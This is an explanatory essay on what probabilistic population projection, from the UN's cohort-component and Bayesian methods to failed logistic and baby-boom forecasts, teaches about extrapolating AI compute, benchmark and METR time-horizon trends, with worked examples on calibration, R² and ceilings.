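# What probabilistic demographic projection teaches about extrapolating AI compute and capability trends

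## What population projections and AI trend forecasts predict

A population projection calculates how many people of each age a country, or the world, will have in some future year. Governments use these projections to plan pensions and infrastructure, and climate scientists use them in their own models. Similarly, AI forecasters, who work in a much younger field, take a quantity that researchers have measured for some years, such as the computing power used to train a model, and extend its trend. The United Nations has published twenty-eight rounds of world population figures since 1951, and in that time demographers have made some large errors and rebuilt their methods. Whether AI forecasters could borrow those methods depends first on what each group is trying to predict.

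### Births, deaths and migration

A country's total fertility rate (TFR) is the average number of children a woman would have if this year's birth rate at each age applied throughout her life. It is the sum of those rates, so if one in ten women at every age from 20 to 39 gave birth in a year, and nobody else did, the TFR would be 20 × 0.1 = 2. The TFR doesn't describe any actual woman's life, because the rates will have changed by the time today's 20-year-olds are 39. Life expectancy at birth is similarly the average number of years newborns would live if this year's death rate at each age applied throughout their lives.

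The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and life expectancy at 73.3 years. Without migration, a population keeps its size in the long run at a fertility rate of about 2.1.

An accounting identity connects these rates to the number of people:

$$P(t+n) = P(t) + B - D + NM$$

Here *P(t)* is the population at the start of a period of *n* years, *B* and *D* are the births and deaths during it, and *NM* is net migration, arrivals minus departures. A country of 10 million with 120,000 births, 90,000 deaths and net migration of 20,000 ends the year with 10.05 million people. In practice, demographers use the cohort-component method, which does this calculation separately for each age and sex and uses a matrix to keep track of the groups. For each year, they move the survivors up one age and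 calculate the number of newborns by applying birth rates to the women of childbearing age.

The identity holds whatever the future rates are, so forecasters have to supply those rates to predict population. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, call this "the hard part" and trace most of the uncertainty about future population to it. The identity does show how today's age structure affects later growth. Most of the women who will give birth in the early 2040s are already alive, and the UN Population Division attributes 79 percent of the world's population growth through 2054 to today's youthful age structure.

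### What AI forecasters measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that training compute for frontier models, the most advanced of their day, has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010. Compute is an input to training, so its growth does not by itself show how much more capable models have become.

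The price of a given capability is what it costs to run the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, such as a certain score on a certain test. Recorded each year, these prices form a cost series. This series is easy to confuse with the price of the best model, which can stay flat or rise while last year's performance gets cheaper.

Ability itself is harder to track. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, often a percentage. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020. Sarma and colleagues report that several models had passed 86 percent by 2024, compared with about 90 percent for human experts. Such a test is saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that a benchmark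 tends to saturate within one to three years. Tracking ability for longer than that requires combining several short-lived tests or measuring something else.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. An AI is less likely to complete longer tasks, and its 50% time horizon is the length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks and gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, which means GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional about 4 minutes. The calculation doesn't include how long the AI takes or any work outside software. The horizon is also a statistical estimate with its own errors, whereas people and arithmetic operations can,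 at least in principle, be counted.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 short-lived benchmarks into a single scale, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and one version of GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that frontier scores rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, the 20 points between the two anchor models represent about 17 months of progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is far broader than the time horizon, but that its unit is harder to interpret.

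### Extending a line

The simplest way to forecast any of these series is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the past values and extend it:

$$\log y = a + bt$$

Here *y* is the quantity, *t* is time in years, *a* fixes the starting level and *b* is the slope. Something that grows by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on this scale. It has doubled once log *y* has risen by log 2, and at slope *b* that takes

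$$T = \frac{\log 2}{b}$$

years, or 0.693/*b* with natural logarithms. This is the doubling time. With *T* in months, the growth over a year is a factor of 2 to the power 12/*T*.

Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon of the best AIs doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)), while doubling every 3.6 months means growing about 10 times a year. The table compares both rates with the low and high ends of the range for training compute.

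| Doubling time | Slope *b* (per year) | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3× | 11× |
| 6 months (compute, low end) | 1.39 | 4× | 16× |
| 4.6 months (compute, high end) | 1.79 | 6× | 36× |
| 3.6 months | 2.31 | 10× | 102× |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so a difference of a few months in doubling time matters a lot. From a horizon of one hour, the top row gives 11 hours after two years and the bottom row gives 102, which is about two and a half working weeks. The same formula fits a falling price, with a negative *b* and *T* as the halving time. Epoch AI fits its line to the ECI scores themselves, so the ECI does not need the logarithm. It has no meaningful doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary.

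Naive extrapolation fits one line or exponential to past data and extends it, with no upper bound, no information from other series and no allowance for a break. For example, the top score on MMLU roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, and growth at the same rate would take it to about 170 percent in 2028, above the maximum possible score of 100 percent. Early population projections also assumed a doubling period or some other fixed rule of growth, according to *An Overview of Population Projections* (Vanella, Deschermeier and Wilke, 2020). Sarma and colleagues write that extrapolation in AI assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They also note that the method did reasonably well with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A straight line on a log scale can therefore be hard to beat, and a more elaborate model is worth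 using only if it forecasts better.

### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

Vanella and colleagues distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection calculates how large a population will be if fertility, mortality and migration follow given paths, while a forecast states what its maker expects to happen. A projection can therefore be correct even if nobody expects the future it describes. For instance, the UN calculates what would happen if all international migration stopped at once, to see how much of future growth depends on migration. Readers tend to miss this distinction. Nathan Keyfitz, a demographer whom Vanella and colleagues quote, had already observed in the 1970s that demographers produce projections and their readers treat them as forecasts.

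Demographers blur the distinction between projections and forecasts. The UN Population Division builds its main "medium" projection from the average of thousands of simulated paths for fertility and mortality. Its glossary describes such an average as the most likely outcome, which effectively makes the projection a forecast. The same happens with statements about AI. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, reason that AI agents could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s if the seven-month doubling holds, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists. Both are projections, and turning them into a forecast would require estimating how likely each condition is.

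Scenarios also lack stated probabilities. The UN has for decades published high and low variants around its medium projection. In the latest high scenario, women in every country have half a child more on average than in the medium one from 2034 on, and in the low scenario they have half a child fewer. Raftery and colleagues stress that these variants have no probabilistic interpretation, so a reader cannot tell whether the actual outcome has a 90% or a 50% chance of falling between them.

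A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The UN Population Division now simulates 2,000 futures for each country, each with its own path of fertility, life expectancy and migration. The 80% interval for a given year is the range that remains after removing the 200 highest and 200 lowest populations. Using an earlier version of the method, Raftery and colleagues got an interval of 96 to 184 million people for Egypt in 2100. Egypt's old high and low fertility variants happened to fall close to the limits of the 80% interval for fertility, but nobody could have known that before doing the simulation, and it may not hold for other countries. Simulation can also give the probability of an event, which a set of scenarios can't. The UN Population Division gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak within this century. A decade earlier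 it gave about 30%, so such probabilities can change substantially.

### Calibration

A forecaster's stated probabilities are useful only if they are roughly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the probabilities imply. (The UN's glossary uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a model to fit observed data.) If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 intervals, each with a stated probability of 80%, about 80 of them will contain the outcome. When the outcomes are independent, chance typically moves the count by about four in either direction, so 76 or 85 is no cause for concern. A count of 60 means the intervals were much too narrow, and a count of 97 means they were too wide.

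A few forecasts are weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone whose "80%" intervals contain the outcome only half the time still has a nearly one in five chance of being right on at least four of five forecasts. The evidence is even weaker when outcomes are correlated, since a pandemic that lowers life expectancy in fifty countries is closer to one surprise than to fifty. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster could score perfectly by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an impossible one the fifth time. Among well-calibrated intervals, narrower ones are more informative.

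### How far the comparison holds

Demographic projection and AI forecasting are similar enough to compare. Both work from short series. Raftery and colleagues had at most twelve five-year data points for most countries, and METR's plot has 26 AIs. Feedback is slow in both, since few of the people who project the population of 2100 will see it, and Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on when human-level AI will arrive. Both also influence policy. International organisations use the UN's figures for planning, and Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's plot with helping to start a campaign for slower AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The comparison is weakest on the number of cases. The UN covers 237 countries and areas, many of which have already been through the changes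 that others are starting, so a demographer can learn about one from the rest and check intervals against many outcomes at once. AI has a single frontier, which a few companies advance with similar chips and methods, and there is no earlier case to learn from. The ages of people now alive also settle much of a population's next thirty years, and it is hard to name an AI series whose future is settled to the same degree.

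## Where single-line forecasts went wrong

### The baby boom

In the 1930s American demographers expected a small and ageing population. Expert projections held fertility roughly constant at its low level, which implied slow growth, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. *Predicting a “Mature Population”* (2015) reports that in 1938 the National Resources Board, a federal planning body, declared that the country was on the road to a "mature population". *Population projections 50 years into the future are fantasy* quotes a 1930 article whose author was certain that no more than 185 million people would live in the United States in 2000.

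The demographers Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton produced their third set of projections for federal planners late in 1942. Their calculations were sound, since Whelpton had helped develop the cohort-component method, which the UN still uses. Their high projection combined high fertility with low mortality, and their low projection did the opposite. Both left out immigration and assumed small war losses. The resulting range for April 1945, less than three years ahead, was 137.3 to 137.7 million people.

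*Forecasts of the Population of the United States, 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel, 1947), a report for the Census Bureau, compared the old projections with the actual population of 139.3 million. That was 1.5 million above the top of a range only 0.4 million wide, even though the war had caused some 200,000 extra deaths. Immigrants, returning citizens and unusually low civilian death rates accounted for part of the excess, but most of it was babies. The old projections allowed for at most 12.0 million children under five, and there were 13.1 million.

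The total population was 1.1 percent above the highest projection, while the number of young children was 8.9 percent above it. Most people alive at the end of a short projection were already alive at its start, so the total can be nearly right even when the fertility assumption is badly wrong.

Whelpton and colleagues corrected the starting population but hardly changed the assumptions. They thought "only relatively unimportant changes" were advisable because the surge in births had come from events peculiar to the war years. But the Census Bureau's director warned in the report's opening letter that the birth rate was fluctuating unusually and that it would be some years before anyone could judge the long-run significance. The report also states that actual birth and death rates will certainly differ from the assumed ones.

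Even so, their highest series projected 18 percent too few births for 1945 to 1949. Their projections for 1970 ranged from 152 to 177 million people, and the population reached 177 million in 1959. Business Insider compares the baseline of 163 million for 2000 with the actual U.S. population of 282 million. The baby boom explains only part of that gap, because the only series that Whelpton and colleagues extended to 2000 assumed no immigration. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, the economist Joseph S. Davis called the upsurge "wholly unexpected" and attributed it to more people marrying, people marrying younger, and higher birth rates.

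Later forecasters at the Census Bureau had similar trouble. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* examines seventeen of the bureau's forecasts, with starting years from 1947 to 1994, and finds that they missed turning points, particularly in fertility and immigration. Simply assuming constant rates often did better, so the demographers' views about where rates were heading often made the forecasts worse. Constant rates were not a reliable assumption either, since experts had also assumed them before the baby boom. The forecasts of the 1990s were much more accurate, probably because rates had settled down, according to the study. A forecaster's good recent record may therefore reflect a period of stable rates rather than skill.

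### Half a child either way

Demographers usually expressed uncertainty through high and low variants, such as the UN's, which set fertility half a child per woman above and below the medium projection. The older method that Raftery and colleagues set out to replace had no variants for life expectancy.

The UN's high and low variants differ from its medium variant by half a child per woman, which is 10 percent of a fertility rate of 5 but 40 percent of a rate of 1.25. In the latest variants, this gap also stays the same from 2034 to the end of the century, although fertility in 2090 is surely harder to predict than fertility in 2035.

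A deeper reason the variants carry no probability is that they shift fertility in every country at once, in the same direction. A fertility rate half a child above the medium projection is an ordinary forecast error in one country, but the probability of the same error everywhere depends on how strongly the countries' errors are correlated.

A made-up case shows how much this matters. Take 100 countries of equal size. The forecast error for each country's fertility has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two countries have correlation ρ. The error in the average fertility of all 100 then has standard deviation

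$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}}$$

Suppose that half a child marks the limits of the 80% interval for each country, as it roughly did for Egypt. If the errors follow a normal distribution, half a child is 1.28σ. With perfectly correlated errors (ρ = 1), the average across countries also has a 20% chance of falling outside the variants. At ρ = 0.25 the chance is about 1%. With independent errors, half a child is nearly thirteen standard deviations of the average, so the average would almost never fall outside. At ρ = 0.25, then, the same pair of variants would be an 80% interval for one country and a 99% interval for the world, and no single probability could describe both.

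The variants can also span far too narrow a range, as the American ones for 1945 did. Forecasters set the width of that range by convention rather than basing it on the size of past errors.

### A straight line through AI time horizons

METR's trend in time horizons is the best-known straight line in AI forecasting. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and then ran 13 frontier models on them. For each model they fitted a curve for its chance of success *p* on a task that takes people time *t*:

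$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes.

They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizons doubled about every seven months. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The line explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms, with the exact figure depending on the data and method. If extended, the line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an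 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Kwa and colleagues first measured models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three months. They judged that an extrapolation from so little data would not be robust, so they extended the series back to 2019 by writing 66 very short tasks, some of which GPT-2 could solve. The longer series gave a steadier slope, but it also averaged the recent pace with several slower years. The model o3 lay above this long-run trend by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

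Whelpton and colleagues had faced much the same choice in 1947. The newest data had departed from the old trend, but there were too few points to establish a new one, and the forecasters had defensible reasons for keeping the old one. Kwa and colleagues did publish the alternative, writing that a one-month horizon could arrive as soon as early 2027 if the 2024–2025 pace continued. They said they had low confidence in that pace because it rested on seven models.

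The faster pace has so far been the better guide. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, they would have doubled three times by then and reached just under 7 hours. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached about 12 hours.

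Some critics think that extrapolations of METR's trend are far too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different quantities, and an accurate forecast of METR's horizon could still be a poor forecast of what AI does in an office. METR's trend describes software tasks with a clear test of success, and METR's own update found models much weaker at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results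 useful.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40.

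Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

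The table converts these figures into doubling times, starting from five hours and allowing twelve months.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time required | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 7.6 months | Cotra's 20th percentile in January |
| 16 hours | 7 months | Long-run trend of Kwa and colleagues |
| 24 hours | 5.3 months | Cotra's median in January |
| 40 hours | 4 months | Cotra's 80th percentile in January |
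| 50 hours | 3.6 months | Pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November |
| 100 hours | 2.8 months | Lower end of Cotra's guess in March |

The November figures do not yet show which of Cotra's forecasts was better. The 27 hours that METR reported is close to her January median and far below her March guess, which seems to favor the January forecast. But extrapolating from the November doubling time gives about 50 hours, which is above her 80th percentile and would support the March revision.

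Neither reading is safe, because METR changed the tasks. It released a revised set two weeks after Cotra's original forecast, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. People had completed only 5 of the revised set's 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The November update added tasks far longer than those in the original set. The March guess was explicitly about tasks like the old ones, and a model that managed 27 hours on the new tasks might have scored higher or lower on those.

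The measurements are also too imprecise to separate the two forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated METR's horizons to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Applied to 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, which contains Cotra's entire January range. To score the forecasts cleanly, METR would have to run the models of late 2026 on the tasks of January 2026, which had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

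### Slope, interval and break

A forecaster who extends a single trend line can misestimate its slope, give an interval too narrow to reflect uncertainty about the slope, or ignore the chance that the trend will break. These errors often occur together, but they need different remedies.

A wrong slope throws a forecast off far more than a wrong starting level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month from there would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, about 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years. Better measurement is the remedy for a wrong slope, but for time horizons there is little left to gain from it. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved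 by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, whereas the gap between doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months is almost 50 percent.

The choice of unit also affects the slope. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years required little improvement in capability. The fast growth since then is harder to dismiss because it came where difficulty rises more steeply with task length.

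An interval can be too narrow even when the slope is a fair summary of the past. METR now reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, far outside the interval of 166 to 240 days (5.5 to 7.9 months). Kwa and colleagues obtained that interval by resampling their tasks and runs, which shows how much the estimated slope would vary with a different selection of tasks and attempts. This reasonably measures uncertainty about the average pace from 2019 to 2025, but it doesn't measure how likely the pace in 2027 is to resemble that average. They wrote that possible changes in the trend, and doubts about whether it holds for real work, were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". Their range of dates for a one-month horizon, mid-2028 to mid-2030, left both out, so it is not a prediction interval.

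Cotra's January range was wider, since it was a personal judgement about the future and covered doubling times from 4 to 7.6 months, but it may still have been too narrow. An outcome above 40 hours would be weak evidence of this, because the range was only a 60% interval and left a one-in-five chance of such an outcome. The speed of her revision is stronger evidence. If the upper half of her forecast followed a lognormal curve through the median and the 80th percentile, it gave a horizon of more than 100 hours about a 1 percent chance. Seven weeks later, after one new model, her best guess was above 100 hours. A forecaster who had fully accounted for uncertainty about the slope would rarely need to revise so much after a single noisy measurement.

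Widening the interval does not account for a break in the trend. A forecaster can be very unsure of the slope and still assume it will stay constant, and under that assumption each new observation narrows the range. The American demographers of the 1930s had a long record of low fertility, and more years of the same data would only have made them surer that it would continue. They needed to assign some probability to a lasting change in how many people married and how young, and they could not have estimated that probability from their past data.

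The AI case is milder, because the acceleration of 2024 had already begun when Kwa and colleagues published. They had only a handful of models with which to tell a new trend from noise, and they recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued. They also listed reasons the trend might later slow, such as limits on computing power, or speed up, such as AI that accelerates AI research. Modelling these effects was beyond the scope of the paper, so their numerical interval does not include a break in the trend.

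### Why a close fit is weak evidence

An R² of 0.96 or more sounds like a strong reason to trust a line. The statistic compares the misses of the fitted line with the misses of a much cruder guess, the average of all the data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² compares the distances of the observations *y* from the line with their distances from the average. When a series has a strong upward trend, the average predicts poorly, so almost any rising line looks good by comparison. METR's horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold rise, or nearly twelve doublings. If models were spread evenly across those doublings, an R² of 0.96 would still leave a typical miss of about 0.7 doublings, a factor of 1.6. Extending the series back to 2019 also widens the range, which raises R² even if the line fits the recent models no better.

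Conversely, a flat series can be easy to forecast even if a trend line fitted to it has a low R². If a country's fertility rate varies slightly around 2 for thirty years, the line's R² is near zero because there is no trend. Yet a forecast of 2 for the following year would probably be very accurate.

R² can also stay high after the trend has changed. Imagine a quantity that doubles every seven months for five years and then every 3.6 months for a sixth year, measured twice a year without error. A single line fitted to the logarithms of the 13 measurements has an R² of 0.99. The line's doubling time is 6.4 months rather than the current 3.6, and if the faster growth continues, the quantity will be 15 times higher than the line predicts after two more years. The only visible warning is the last point, which is about twice as high as the line. It is easy to mistake one such point for chance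 variation, especially in noisy real data.

The statistic also does little to distinguish an exponential from similar curves. Kwa and colleagues rejected a straight line through the raw horizons and a hyperbola because both fit poorly, but they could not rule out every alternative. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and so does a curve whose growth rate is slowly rising. They argued that, with 12 frontier models, fitting the extra parameters of such curves would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast. Their argument supports fitting the simplest line to the data from 2019 to 2025, but it gives no reason to expect the horizons of 2030 to fall on that line.

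## Ceilings and S-shaped curves

No population and no stock of computer chips can grow exponentially forever. A forecaster who wants to allow for this can replace the exponential with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which levels off at a ceiling. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve. Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, first proposed it for populations in 1838, and the American scientists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at it independently in 1920. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reproduces their reasoning. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its present size and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support". As an equation, this is

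$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

where *y* is the population, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Its solution is

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1+Ce^{-rt}}$$

where *C* depends on the starting level.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is *r*(1 − *y/K*). It starts close to *r*, falls to half of *r* when the population reaches half its ceiling, and then approaches zero. The halfway point is also the inflection, where the number of people added each year is greatest. The curve is symmetric around this point, as *Hyperbolastic growth models* explains, so doubling the value at the inflection gives the ceiling. The percentage growth rate never rises, so a series whose doubling time is getting shorter isn't following a logistic curve.

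### Estimating a ceiling from early data

A logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential when it is far below its ceiling. Suppose a quantity is 1 hour today and has been doubling about every seven months. The table shows its path with a ceiling of 100 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours and no ceiling.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
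|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 54 | 104 | 116 |
| 6 | 93 | 555 | 1,248 |

The three histories agree to within about 1 percent. Two years from now, the lower ceiling reduces the value by only 9 percent, too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's. Four years after that, it reduces the value by 93 percent.

The same problem makes fitted ceilings unstable. If quite different ceilings fit the past data almost equally well, small errors in the latest measurements can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons, because the early part of the curve allows "small differences in the underlying data to yield wildly different asymptotes".

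### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed fitted their curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give it as

$$y = \frac{197.27}{1+67.32\,e^{-0.0313x}}$$

with *y* in millions and *x* in years since 1780. The ceiling is about 197 million. The inflection falls in 1914, four years after the last census in the fit, so Pearl and Reed had estimated the ceiling entirely from data before the bend.

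The curve did well at first. It was 1.6 percent too high for 1920, 0.3 percent too low for 1930 and 3.7 percent too high for 1940. After the 1940 census, Pearl and colleagues fitted a new curve to all sixteen censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve's typical error on those censuses was 0.9 million people, compared with 1.4 million for the old one. They judged that both curves fitted very well and declined to say which would better predict the 1950 census.

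The 1920 curve predicted the 1950 population better than the new one. It gave 148.7 million and the new curve gave 143.8 million, while the census counted 151.3 million. Adding three more censuses had improved the fit but made the forecast worse, because slow growth in the 1930s lowered the estimated ceiling just before the baby boom. According to Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, the census counted 179.3 million people in 1960 and 203.2 million in 1970, so the population passed both curves' ceilings during the 1960s. By 2000 it had reached 281.4 million, 52 percent above the original curve. A logistic fit to all the censuses up to 2000 puts the ceiling at 443 million, and there is no obvious reason to trust that figure more than the earlier ones.

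Pearl and colleagues had said that a population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" occurred in the conditions of its growth. If one did, they would fit a new curve. This condition was candid, but it made the theory hard to refute, since a forecaster can attribute any large miss to changed conditions. The theory also gave no probability for such a change, which a user of the forecast would most want to know.

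Pearl applied the curve to the whole world too. Time's *Flattened Population* reports that he expected world population, then about 2.1 billion, to level off at 2.6 billion roughly 160 years later. The actual population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s and is now above eight billion.

### Limits to life expectancy

Life expectancy seems a better candidate for a ceiling, since human bodies wear out, but experts have been poor at predicting where that ceiling is. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected published limits and found that life expectancy had passed them on average five years after publication. In 1928, for example, the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at just under 65 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it. Oeppen and Vaupel also found that the world's highest national life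 expectancy had risen almost linearly since 1840.

Later evidence suggests that gains in life expectancy have slowed. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that gains had generally slowed since 1990, and they think it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men will live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing. Olshansky had argued in 1990 that life expectancy at age 50 was unlikely to exceed 35 more years, a limit that Japanese women passed in 1996. That error doesn't rule out a slowdown, which other researchers have also found using different methods. *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains* (Andrade, Camarda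 and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compares people in rich countries by year of birth. It estimates that gains for those born after 1938 are between a third and a half smaller than for those born earlier in the century, although this partly rests on forecasts because many of these people are still alive.

Slower gains don't imply a ceiling. Life expectancy could rise by one year per decade instead of two and still not reach a limit by 2100. Demographers therefore needed a model in which gains could slow without stopping at a preset level.

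### Limiting the pace instead of the level

The UN's model makes the next gain in life expectancy depend on the level a country has already reached. Raftery and colleagues write it as

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + g(\ell_t) + e_t$$

where ℓ is female life expectancy, *t* counts five-year periods, *g* is the expected gain and *e* is a random error. The function *g* is a double logistic, the sum of two S-shaped pieces:

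$$g(\ell) = \frac{k}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-A_2\Delta_2)}{\Delta_2}\right)} + \frac{z-k}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-\Delta_2-\Delta_3-A_2\Delta_4)}{\Delta_4}\right)}$$

The first piece is near zero while life expectancy is below Δ₁, then climbs to *k* over the next Δ₂ years of life expectancy. Gains stay near *k* for another Δ₃ years of life expectancy. The second piece is negative, since *z* is normally smaller than *k*, and it lowers the gain from *k* to *z* over the next Δ₄ years. The gain then stays close to *z* however high life expectancy goes.

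*A*₁ and *A*₂ are constants that set how sharply each piece bends. In the fertility version of the model they are 2 ln 9 (about 4.4) and 0.5, so each piece makes 80 percent of its change within its own stretch. In an invented example with those values, a country's gains speed up between 30 and 50 years, peak near *k* = 3, slow down between 60 and 80, and settle at *z* = 0.8.

| Life expectancy | Expected gain over five years |
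|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 years |
| 55 | 2.8 years |
| 70 | 1.9 years |
| 85 | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 0.8 years |

UN analysts used to pick one of five preset versions of this curve for each country. Raftery and colleagues instead estimate each country's six parameters from its own data, supplemented by data from other countries. They cap the long-run gain *z* at 1.15 years per five-year period, the upper end of a 99.9% confidence interval for how fast the record life expectancy has risen over 170 years. At that pace, a country with a life expectancy of 85 in 2025 would reach about 102 in 2100. At half the pace, it would reach about 94. The model allows both outcomes, so forecasters can account for the slowdown that Olshansky and colleagues describe without settling the dispute over a limit.

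The fertility version has the same form, but change is slow at both ends. The decline starts slowly from a level of typically 4 to 8 children per woman, is fastest about halfway down, and nearly stops at low fertility. That slowdown acts as a soft floor, which can be wrong in the same way as Pearl's ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post on S-shaped forecasts, shows a series of UN projections in which falling birth rates soon level off, while the actual rates kept falling. Limiting the pace of change works only if the curve has the right pace at each fertility level.

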